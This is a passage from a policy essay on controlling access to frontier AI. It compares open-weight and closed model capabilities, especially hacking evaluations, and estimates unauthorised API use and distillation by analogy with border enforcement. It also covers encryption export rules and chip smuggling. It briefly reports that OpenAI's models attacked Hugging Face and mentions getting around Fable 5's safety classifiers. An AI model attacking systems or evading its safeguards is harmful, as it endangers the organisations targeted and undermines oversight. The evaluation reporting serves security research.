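How much open release weakens the controls on closed models depends on how good the open models are. SCSP reports scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests.

The score of 158 is meaningful only relative to other scores. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a ten-point gap should represent the same difference in ability anywhere on it. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in, which may be why it elsewhere gives Fable 5 a score of 161, with a plausible range of 158 to 169. That range is more than twice as wide as the reported gap between the two models.

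There are two simple ways to turn five points into months. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, five points take

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months.

The other way is to look up when a closed model first scored 158. GPT-5.5 did so on 23 April, 12 weeks before K3's launch, and GPT-5.4 Pro had come within half a point in early March, 19 weeks before. So K3 was about three to four and a half months behind at launch. Lambert gave a similar estimate in Interconnects, writing that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

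All of this describes the situation in July. American companies have released stronger closed models since then, so the gap in December is no longer five points. Averages over several models are a better guide to the usual lag.

| Who measured it, and on what | Published | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
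| AISI, hacking tasks, open models from January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks, two open models from 2026 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag did not shrink between Epoch AI's two estimates, which put the average gap at 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in May 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, not four, so points don't convert neatly into months. The best score rises in jumps, so a new open model can look three months behind one week and six months behind the next.

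The true lag may be longer than the general index suggests. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests may also be harder in other ways, but open models that had partly learned the public questions would show this pattern. Semafor makes the same complaint about K3, comparing the tests to take-home exams on which it is easy to cheat.

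Hardware adds to the delay for some people. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. But anyone who can't wait can rent a larger machine or pay a company to run K3.

### A small gap in general, a large one in hacking

A general score can hide big differences in a particular skill. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's hacking ability. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The most serious result was the ability to run any code on the victim's computer. The strongest models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment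 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so the result applies to the many small companies that are badly protected.

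These figures also make closed models look more useful to an attacker than they are. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 may already be more useful than Fable 5 to a criminal who can't get around Fable 5's classifiers.

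Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on the network test cost $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker with a thousand possible victims may prefer 70 V4-Pro runs to one Claude run for about the same money.

By October, three months after K3 failed to take over any browser in the government test, open models had improved again. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the browser's public code before users receive it in an update. Epoch found that Zhipu's open GLM-5.3 could work backwards from these fixes to attacks that succeed when a victim clicks a link. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The test isn't directly comparable with the one on Chrome, because a published fix gives an attacker a different starting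 point from a known flaw.

### What are a few months worth?

If an open model matches a closed one after five months, controls on the closed model delay access to that level of capability by at most five months. How much the delay matters depends on what people do in that time.

A longer lag between closed and open models can greatly reduce the harm from software flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. If defenders repaired a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 41 per cent would still be vulnerable after four months and 21 per cent after seven, so three extra months would roughly halve the number of vulnerable systems.

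Delaying attackers by months helps only if defenders can use the model in the meantime. Access to Mythos Preview helped the few partners on its list, such as Apple and JPMorganChase, but not a district hospital, and the June order briefly cut those partners off from its successor too.

The Firefox result also shows the limits of preparation. Developers can't fix a flaw before somebody discovers it, and updates take days or weeks to follow a public fix, however long the lag was. After the open model arrives, the only protection is faster updates.

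A lag of a few months helps much less in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily obtained materials. Vaccines and other defences would take years, even with an effort like the one against COVID-19. If the defence takes four years, a four-month lag covers one twelfth of that time. Delaying the danger is still useful, but the world would be almost as unprepared after four months as it was before. The important decision in that case is whether to publish the open model at all.

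Delay has no safety value for writing, translation and most programming, where nobody needs protecting from the model, but it has plenty of commercial value. Lambert thinks good open models will reduce the profits of the leading closed developers and leave them less to invest in the next generation. He welcomes this, partly because it would give society longer to adapt.

The lag also affects how much a stolen model is worth. A criminal gang that stole Fable 5 in June would have had a head start of a few months over people who waited for an open equivalent. A government might well pay for that head start. Most other thieves would find it easier to wait for the free model. If so, open release may be one reason nobody has put a stolen frontier model on the internet, though the leading companies' security could also explain that.

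### The July letter

Kimi K3 alarmed American officials, some of whom reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter defending open weights. It had 25 signatories that day, according to Lichtenberg (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

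The signed statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that open models let small firms and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and free customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that nobody can take back published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models just as good. It adds that closed models can be broken into or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

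The December report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security strengthens the point about closed models. Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked the company, it used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

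Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. He says hospitals can't adapt as fast as the gangs that extort money from them, which can change their methods in a week. That seems right for hospitals, which often run old software they can't easily replace. His point is less clearly true of large technology companies, whose engineers can change a system overnight.

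Many of the signatories gain from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs chips. OpenAI's support is more surprising, since it sells closed models. But its releases show how a company can publish weights without giving up its lead. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scores nine points higher on Epoch's index.

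Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never asked for one, and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, because few attackers are legitimate American businesses. He disagreed with the signatories about defence. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and his main example was biology.

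Amodei and the signatories both oppose a ban, but they are further apart than that suggests, because he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. A closed model that fails might still be sold with stronger safeguards around it. An open model can't rely on those safeguards, so its developer would have to change the model itself or not publish it. Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open release safer, but for now a strict test would stop some open models that a closed developer could still sell.

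Lambert, whose newsletter signed the letter, takes a position between the two. He thinks little harm would have followed if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in July, and that people have exaggerated the risk. But he doesn't expect that to remain true of stronger models. He would like the best ones to stay closed for several months before open equivalents appear, and he calls this lag a "natural buffer". So even one of the best-known advocates of open weights values the delay. But he doubts that governments can make it much longer, since people can always get hold of a digital file that someone has published.

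The length of the lag now depends largely on decisions in China. The week K3 came out, President Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI, and Alibaba announced that it would publish a model with 2.4 trillion weights. Lambert reads this as a sign that the Chinese government sees no serious risk in current models. If the US government required strict testing and the Chinese government required none, American developers would publish less, but Moonshot would still publish its next model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to some of it, because a biological weapon made with an open model would threaten China too.

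## Can anyone tell what share of unauthorised access is stopped?

Unauthorised use of a closed model is harder to detect and count than the open publication of weights, such as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, because unauthorised users try to look like ordinary customers. Anthropic knows how many accounts it has banned, but not how many similar ones it has missed. Border guards likewise can count the people they arrest, but not everyone who gets past them.

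The number that a provider detects is

D = qU,

where U is the number of unauthorised accounts and q is the share of them that the provider finds. Suppose it finds 10,000 one year and 20,000 the next. There may be twice as many unauthorised accounts, or the provider may have become twice as good at finding them. The total could even have halved, from 100,000 to 50,000, if detection improved from 10 to 40 per cent.

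D also depends on where the provider looks. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without that search, Anthropic would have counted fewer efforts, even though the researchers would have used Claude just as much.

### Footprints and surveys

The U.S. Code requires the Department of Homeland Security to publish yearly estimates of undetected entries. The department may base these on observed crossings, surveys, sensors and records of repeat arrests.

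The most direct method is to count known escapes. Border Patrol agents record a "got-away" when they see someone cross and then lose them, or when footprints or a tripped sensor show that someone has crossed. Dividing arrests by arrests plus got-aways gives an estimate of the share caught. But people who cross undetected are in neither count, so the estimate is too high. The Department of Homeland Security's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) calls this the "denominator problem". It may get worse at busy times, when agents leave the border to process the people they have arrested.

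Better surveillance can make border agents appear less effective even when they are stopping a larger share of people. Suppose 1,000 people try to cross, and agents catch 500 and find traces of 100 others. The agents appear to have stopped 500 of 600 people, or 83 per cent. With new cameras, they catch 600 and see 300 of the remaining 400. The apparent rate falls to 67 per cent, although the true rate has risen from 50 to 60 per cent.

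Surveying migrants directly avoids some of this. Interviewers for EMIF, a Mexican survey, ask people whom the United States has just sent back how often agents caught them and whether they plan to try again. The answers depend on where the interviewers are stationed and whom they meet. The pandemic also halted EMIF for most of 2021 and 2022, and the department could not run its statistical model for either year.

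### What repeat arrests reveal

In the 1990s Thomas Espenshade, an American demographer, developed a way to estimate successful crossings from repeat arrests. According to the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*, his method assumes that people keep trying until they get in and that their chance of success is the same each time.

Let p be the chance that agents catch someone on any one attempt, and C the average number of captures before that person gets in. With probability 1 − p the person gets in at once, with no capture. With probability p agents catch the person, who is then back at the start with one capture already counted. So

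C = p(1 + C), which gives C = p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.5, agents make one arrest for each person who eventually gets in, and at p = 0.9 they make nine. So if they make 90,000 arrests in a year, 90,000 people got in if p is 0.5, but only 10,000 if p is 0.9.

The number of arrests is therefore of little use without p, which researchers can estimate from fingerprints if Espenshade's assumptions hold. If everyone who is caught tries again, the share caught a second time is p. For example, if agents arrest 1,000 people for the first time and later arrest 400 of them again, p is 0.4.

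This step fails if some people give up. If only a share s of those caught try again, the share caught a second time is ps. An analyst who sees 25 per cent caught again, and assumes that everybody retried, will conclude that p is 0.25 and that three people got in for every arrest. But if half of those caught gave up, p was 0.5 and only one person got in for every arrest. The analyst has overestimated successful entries threefold and missed that a third of the people who set out were deterred and never got in. The error is only in the estimate of p. The formula for captures per entry still holds across the whole group, because giving up reduces later captures and later entries in the same proportion.

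A National Academies panel concluded in *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* that arrest records alone are not enough to separate p from s. EMIF interviews showed that some people did give up, and that their share had grown. IDA, a research institute that works for the US government, therefore combined arrest records with survey estimates of how many people gave up (IDA, 2015), and the department's own model does the same.

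The estimated share of people caught depends heavily on the method. Of the people in EMIF whom agents first caught in 2009, 75.4 per cent reported only one capture. If nobody gave up, that implies a p of about 25 per cent. The department's model puts the share caught that year at 43 per cent, and the agents' observations put it at 71 per cent. For every 100 arrests, these rates imply about 300, 133 and 40 successful entries. The figures don't cover exactly the same people, but that is unlikely to explain a range this wide.

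### Estimates for the Mexican border

The department has published two series for the share of unlawful crossers whom agents catch.

| Fiscal year | Statistical model | Agents' observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 32.5% | – |
| 2006 | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| 2013 | 50.6% | 71.0% |
| 2019 | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| 2020 | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| 2022 | – | 78.5% |

Both series rise over the long run, which is some evidence that agents caught a larger share. But part of the rise in the model comes from a change in who was crossing. The model counts every family, unaccompanied child and asylum seeker as caught, because these people usually hand themselves in. If agents catch half of 1,000 people who try to evade them, the rate is 50 per cent. If another 1,000 people then walk up to an agent and ask for asylum, the rate rises to 75 per cent, even though agents are no better at catching people who try to evade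 them.

For 2018 and 2019, the model estimated fewer successful entries than agents had observed, which made its estimate of undetected entries negative. The department raised the estimate to zero but said it did not believe the true number was zero.

Officials have not yet found a better model. The Border Patrol is developing a simulation of the terrain, sensors and agents at each of its stations, but the department's statisticians thought the simulation's estimate of got-aways was too high. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) adds that nobody can fully check any estimate of undetected entries against known data. It also reports that the department still had not tested how well its existing method, which dates from 2016, predicts how many people give up.

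The share of people stopped and the number who get in need separate measurements because both can fall at once, as they did in the newest figures. The Washington Times (2026) reported that agents caught or turned back 82.1 per cent of the 394,009 people they detected in fiscal 2025, down from 86.2 per cent the year before. Yet the number who got away fell from more than 250,000 to about 70,000, because far fewer people came.

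Repeat arrests in the same year would have misled anyone who relied on Espenshade's assumptions. The share of people whom agents caught more than once in 12 months rose from 5.7 to 9.2 per cent, which would normally suggest that agents were catching more of those who tried. But the share stopped went down, which suggests the reverse. The most likely explanation is that s changed because agents had almost stopped releasing people into the country, so more of those they caught had a reason to try again.

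None of these figures includes people who wanted to cross but stayed at home. Those people are part of W, the number who would cross if it were lawful, so even a perfect count of arrests and escapes would not be enough to tell whether the border is de facto open.

### How long does an account last?

A person whom agents catch at the border usually hasn't got far. An AI provider normally bans an account after it has already answered some requests. What matters to an excluded user is how much of the time they have an account that works. If an account lasts L days before a ban and takes r days to replace, access is available for

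L / (L + r)

of the time. With L = 9 and r = 1, that is 90 per cent. These values are invented, because Anthropic has not published real ones.

In this example the provider bans the user about 36 times a year, and the user still has access nine days out of ten. If faster detection halves the life of each account to four and a half days, bans will rise to about 66 a year and access will fall to 82 per cent. The provider could achieve the same reduction with only about 33 bans by making accounts take two days to replace instead of one. If it published only its number of bans, it would seem twice as active with faster detection, although the user would have the same access in both cases. More frequent bans do cost the user more in replacement accounts, which the formula leaves out.

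The limited evidence suggests that banned accounts are replaced quickly. Qian wrote that a reseller's suppliers can set up a new account within hours. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not sell it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through other companies whose agreements with Anthropic allowed them not to keep records.

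Spare accounts help even more. Suppose a transfer station has three accounts, each available 90 per cent of the time and able to carry all of its traffic. If the bans are independent, all three will be down at once only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³), or about nine hours a year. If the provider can find all three and close them together, the station is again available only 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before it acts, instead of banning them individually. By this arithmetic that is the right approach, though Alibaba's second pool of accounts shows that a large customer can prepare for it.

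Espenshade's method is hard to apply here because it depends on recognising the same person twice. The Border Patrol has fingerprints, but a banned reseller comes back with a new name, card and phone number. If the provider can't connect the new account to the old one, the repeat rate looks close to zero. The provider might conclude that bans deter people, while an analyst who assumed that everyone tries again would conclude that the provider catches almost nobody. Photo ID would help connect accounts, at least until resellers hire a different person for each check.

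One account can also have many users. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning the account cut them all off for a while.

### What the published counts leave out

Anthropic has not published how long accounts lasted, but it has published the numbers of exchanges and fraudulent accounts for several distillation campaigns. The February figures come from Anthropic's first disclosure, the June figures from Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and the rest from the September report.

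| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | Not stated | 670 | – |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 2,800 | 280 |
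| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |

The first three results per account cover different periods, though they look similar. The 670 and 1,150 are totals for whole campaigns, and the 860 is for a single day. Anthropic's counts are rounded, and the Zhipu result holds only if all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts.

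We can't work out from these numbers how long an account survived without knowing when each one opened and closed. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the June letter had run at Alibaba's later peak rate, it would have reached 1,150 exchanges in about 32 hours. Anthropic would then have been closing accounts quickly and Alibaba replacing them just as quickly. But an account that stayed open for all 45 days and sent 26 requests a day would have reached about the same total, and the bans would have come too late to matter.

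The counts also exclude accounts that Anthropic missed. The 25,000 Alibaba accounts it found could be nearly all of 26,000 or a tenth of 250,000, and the average for the detected accounts would be 1,150 either way. The missed accounts may well have behaved differently, since an account that sends six requests a day attracts less attention than one that sends 860.

Even a complete count would not show how much Anthropic stopped, because Alibaba had already received all 28.8 million answers when Anthropic counted them. A rise in border arrests at least means that more people were stopped. Anthropic's totals are closer to a count of got-aways who were detected later from their footprints.

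### Data that would help

Account lifetimes would be the easiest figures to publish. Anthropic could report how many of the accounts it links to resellers were still working after a day, a week and a month, and how soon the same operators returned. It could do this without revealing how it finds the accounts.

Test purchases would measure the detection rate directly. Someone at the provider, or an outside researcher working with it, could buy access from resellers without telling the team that looks for resellers. If the team closed the accounts behind 120 of 200 purchases within a month, its detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of about 7 points either way. Wu and colleagues bought access from 20 relays, so outsiders can make these purchases. The result would apply only to sellers that a buyer can find, not to a private pool like Alibaba's.

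A rough equivalent at the border is a programme that examines a sample of arrivals at official crossings to see what ordinary inspections missed. GAO reports that the sample is too small to estimate unlawful entries and that the programme is not running in fiscal 2026. Providers may find it equally hard to keep paying for checks that mainly produce a statistic.

Grey-market prices are easier to collect. If bans hurt resellers, the price of the same model from the same sellers should rise in the following weeks. But border researchers have learned to be careful with prices. The National Academies panel noted that fewer than 20 per cent of people caught by agents reported whether they had used a smuggler. People who were caught may also have paid less than average, because cheap smugglers are probably worse at avoiding agents. Smugglers' services also vary, from a short walk across the line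 to delivery in a distant city. For transfer stations, a useful index would have to track the price of a genuine answer rather than the advertised price.

Only a survey of excluded users could measure G and W. Researchers could ask programmers in China whether they want to use Claude, whether they used it in the past week and by what route, and what they did the last time an account stopped working. Some would lie or refuse to answer. But the survey would include people who gave up, switched to another model or never tried, none of whom appear in a provider's logs.

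### Has total unauthorised use fallen?

The fifth prediction from the Mexican border was that a new control reduces total traffic, but by less than it reduces traffic on the guarded route. Testing this requires figures for both from before and after the control. Allen and colleagues could estimate the total effect of the American fence because they had Mexican identity-card records, which did not depend on border agents catching anybody. Nobody has published anything comparable for a closed AI model.

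The available evidence shows only that the controls have not ended unauthorised use, since resellers were still trading in October, six months after the ID checks began. The controls may have reduced it a lot, a little or not at all. The growth in Alibaba's detected traffic after June does not show which, because a company that can run thousands of false accounts is the user least likely to give up. A student who lost an account in April and switched to a Chinese model would have reduced total unauthorised use without appearing in any published figure.

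The June shutdown of Fable 5 does not help test the prediction either, because it closed every route, and the prediction is about guarding some routes and leaving others open.

A partial fall is plausible, since every check makes access somewhat harder and some people will give up, but the prediction has not been tested. Surveying Chinese developers in March 2026 and again in the summer would have been a good way to test it on the ID checks. Researchers can do the same with the next new check if they start the survey before the provider announces that check.

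## Does the comparison hold for something that can be copied?

A survey could show how many excluded programmers still reach a closed model, but that number would matter much less once somebody published the weights. Border research has no equivalent event because migrants, unlike model weights, can't be copied.

### People, goods and copies

Border guards who stop 99 of 100 crossers let in one person, and guards who go from catching half of all crossers to catching 60 per cent let in a fifth fewer people. Better guarding of model weights helps only if it prevents or delays the first publication, because once one thief posts the files online, everyone who wants them can have them, even if the company stopped 99 other attempts.

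Weights also travel in the opposite direction from migrants. A migrant goes to the country, much as a reseller's customer sends requests to the provider's computers, but stolen or published weights come to the user. That makes them more like smuggled goods, except that a smuggler needs new stock after each sale, while someone who has the weights can keep making copies.

API access is much easier to take back. Someone who has crossed a border doesn't need the guards' permission again to stay, but a reseller's customer needs the provider's computers to answer every new request. The provider meters those requests and can refuse the next one, so if it serves someone by mistake, that person gets only the answers it gave before it noticed.

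A company can also withhold a product, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to its partners. A state can close its crossing points, but it can't move its border away from a poorer neighbour.

| What gets through | Who gains from one success | Can the controller undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | Yes, by finding and deporting them |
| API access | Everyone who shares the account | Yes, by refusing the next request |
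| Published weights or software | Anyone with a suitable computer | No |
| An AI chip | Whoever holds or rents that chip | Only by seizing it |

Two other American export controls help separate these effects: a past one on encryption software, which anyone could copy, and a current one on AI chips, which hardly anyone can reproduce.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. From 1992 companies could fairly easily get approval to sell software abroad if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a researcher in France, using about 120 workstations, took eight days to find the key this way for a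 message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. The American version had 128-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption for email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges, but even a conviction would not have removed the copies already made.

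The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but refused to allow the export of a disk containing the same source code, the program text that programmers write. In 1997 supporters of PGP took the source code of a new version to Europe as printed books, and dozens of volunteers scanned the pages back into computers. Nobody could do this with a large modern model, because at 3,000 bytes a page, the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would fill about 470 million pages.

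Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because the rules required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption method he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the courts never settled the question. Even if the ruling had stood, it would be of limited use to someone who publishes model weights, because it relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way.

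From January 2000, American companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a single government review. By then, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Many were weak, but foreign buyers who wanted strong encryption no longer needed an American supplier, so the controls were costing American companies sales for little benefit.

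The control kept having an effect after PGP came out in 1991. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and outside the United States that was usually the weak kind. PGP was also hard to use. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with it, and most of them failed. The control went on working for years on people who gave encryption no thought. But it quickly stopped working on the people who most wanted strong encryption, which is a serious weakness because the people a security control is meant to stop are usually determined.

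The weakened software caused trouble long after the rules changed. Browsers and websites kept their old "export-grade" settings to stay compatible with older software. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could make many up-to-date browsers and websites use one of these settings, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. This flaw, known as FREAK, affected about a third of encrypted websites. Researchers found two more flaws with the same origin within a year. Americans were as exposed as anyone else, although the export rules had never limited the software they used at home.

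An AI company could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale if it follows the American security agencies' advice to subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers. If it flags an honest customer and alters the code it gives them, the worse code may stay in that customer's product for years.

### Chips that nobody can copy

The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that China had obtained lawfully or made at home the equivalent of about 1.2 million more. Smuggling therefore supplied about a third of the combined total, though the share could range from a fifth to more than half.

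Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were diverted. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that this is about a quarter of the total, a detection rate based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. After allowing for false allegations and chips that never arrived, it estimates about 530,000. The second method multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by what each might sell, which gives about 700,000. The detection rate has the same role as q in D = qU and is just as uncertain, since Epoch AI's own range for it is 10 to 80 per cent.

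Two other estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because the ChinaTalk estimate starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's dealer method also borrows from CNAS.

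Physical goods leave one kind of evidence that files don't, because two customs services should record each shipment. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large. No AI provider can check its own count of unauthorised users against a second, independent record.

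Chips also fit two of the border predictions better than API access does. Epoch AI estimates that chips resell in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Resellers of Claude advertise discounts instead, because they can get access with free credits or stolen keys, which is not possible with chips. Large operations also dominate the known cases. Of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, 141,000 were in servers from the American company Supermicro, and 111,000 belonged to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing. However, large cases are more likely to attract prosecutors and reporters, and journalists have also found 70 to 100 dealers inside China, many of them small.

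In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro. They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China. In October, agents arrested the owner of a Californian company on charges of smuggling servers worth over $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, with false papers naming acceptable buyers (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that Chinese universities have also bought restricted chips.

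### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies can rent chips instead of smuggling them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters in May that the licence rule has covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. But a Singapore company with no Chinese parent could buy chips, install them elsewhere in South-East Asia and rent them to Alibaba. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this was Megaspeed's business and that it was generally legal. Grunewald also writes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. The growth of renting looks like displacement, although some Chinese companies would have rented anyway, as companies everywhere do.

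Megaspeed may also have moved chips into China. It imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in a late 2025 audit. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If they are right, more than a third of the alleged total in Epoch AI's list would have to be removed, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

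The government acted against renting in November 2026. Under a rule in force since the 19th, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's own units, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already renting out more than that have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

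The same rule formally deleted the export category for closed model weights that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created. The government tightened its control of chips, which smugglers must move one by one, but dropped the control on weights, which it had never enforced.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, his first public admission of this according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had previously called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell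 Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after its inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. In his written statement to the senators, Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had developed technology to help detect it (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). If that technology reliably shows where chips are after a sale, it will give Nvidia a little of the visibility that an API provider already has. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

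Chinese companies can buy some advanced chips legally. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps licensed shipments of each product at half the volume that goes to American customers. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips had entered mainland China this way by November.

The chip controls leak badly, but they still seem to limit China's supply. Since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American companies' larger budgets explain some of that difference. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, and an end to licensed H200 sales, would raise the American lead in computing in 2027 from 6 to 12 times China's total. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17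 times, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself.

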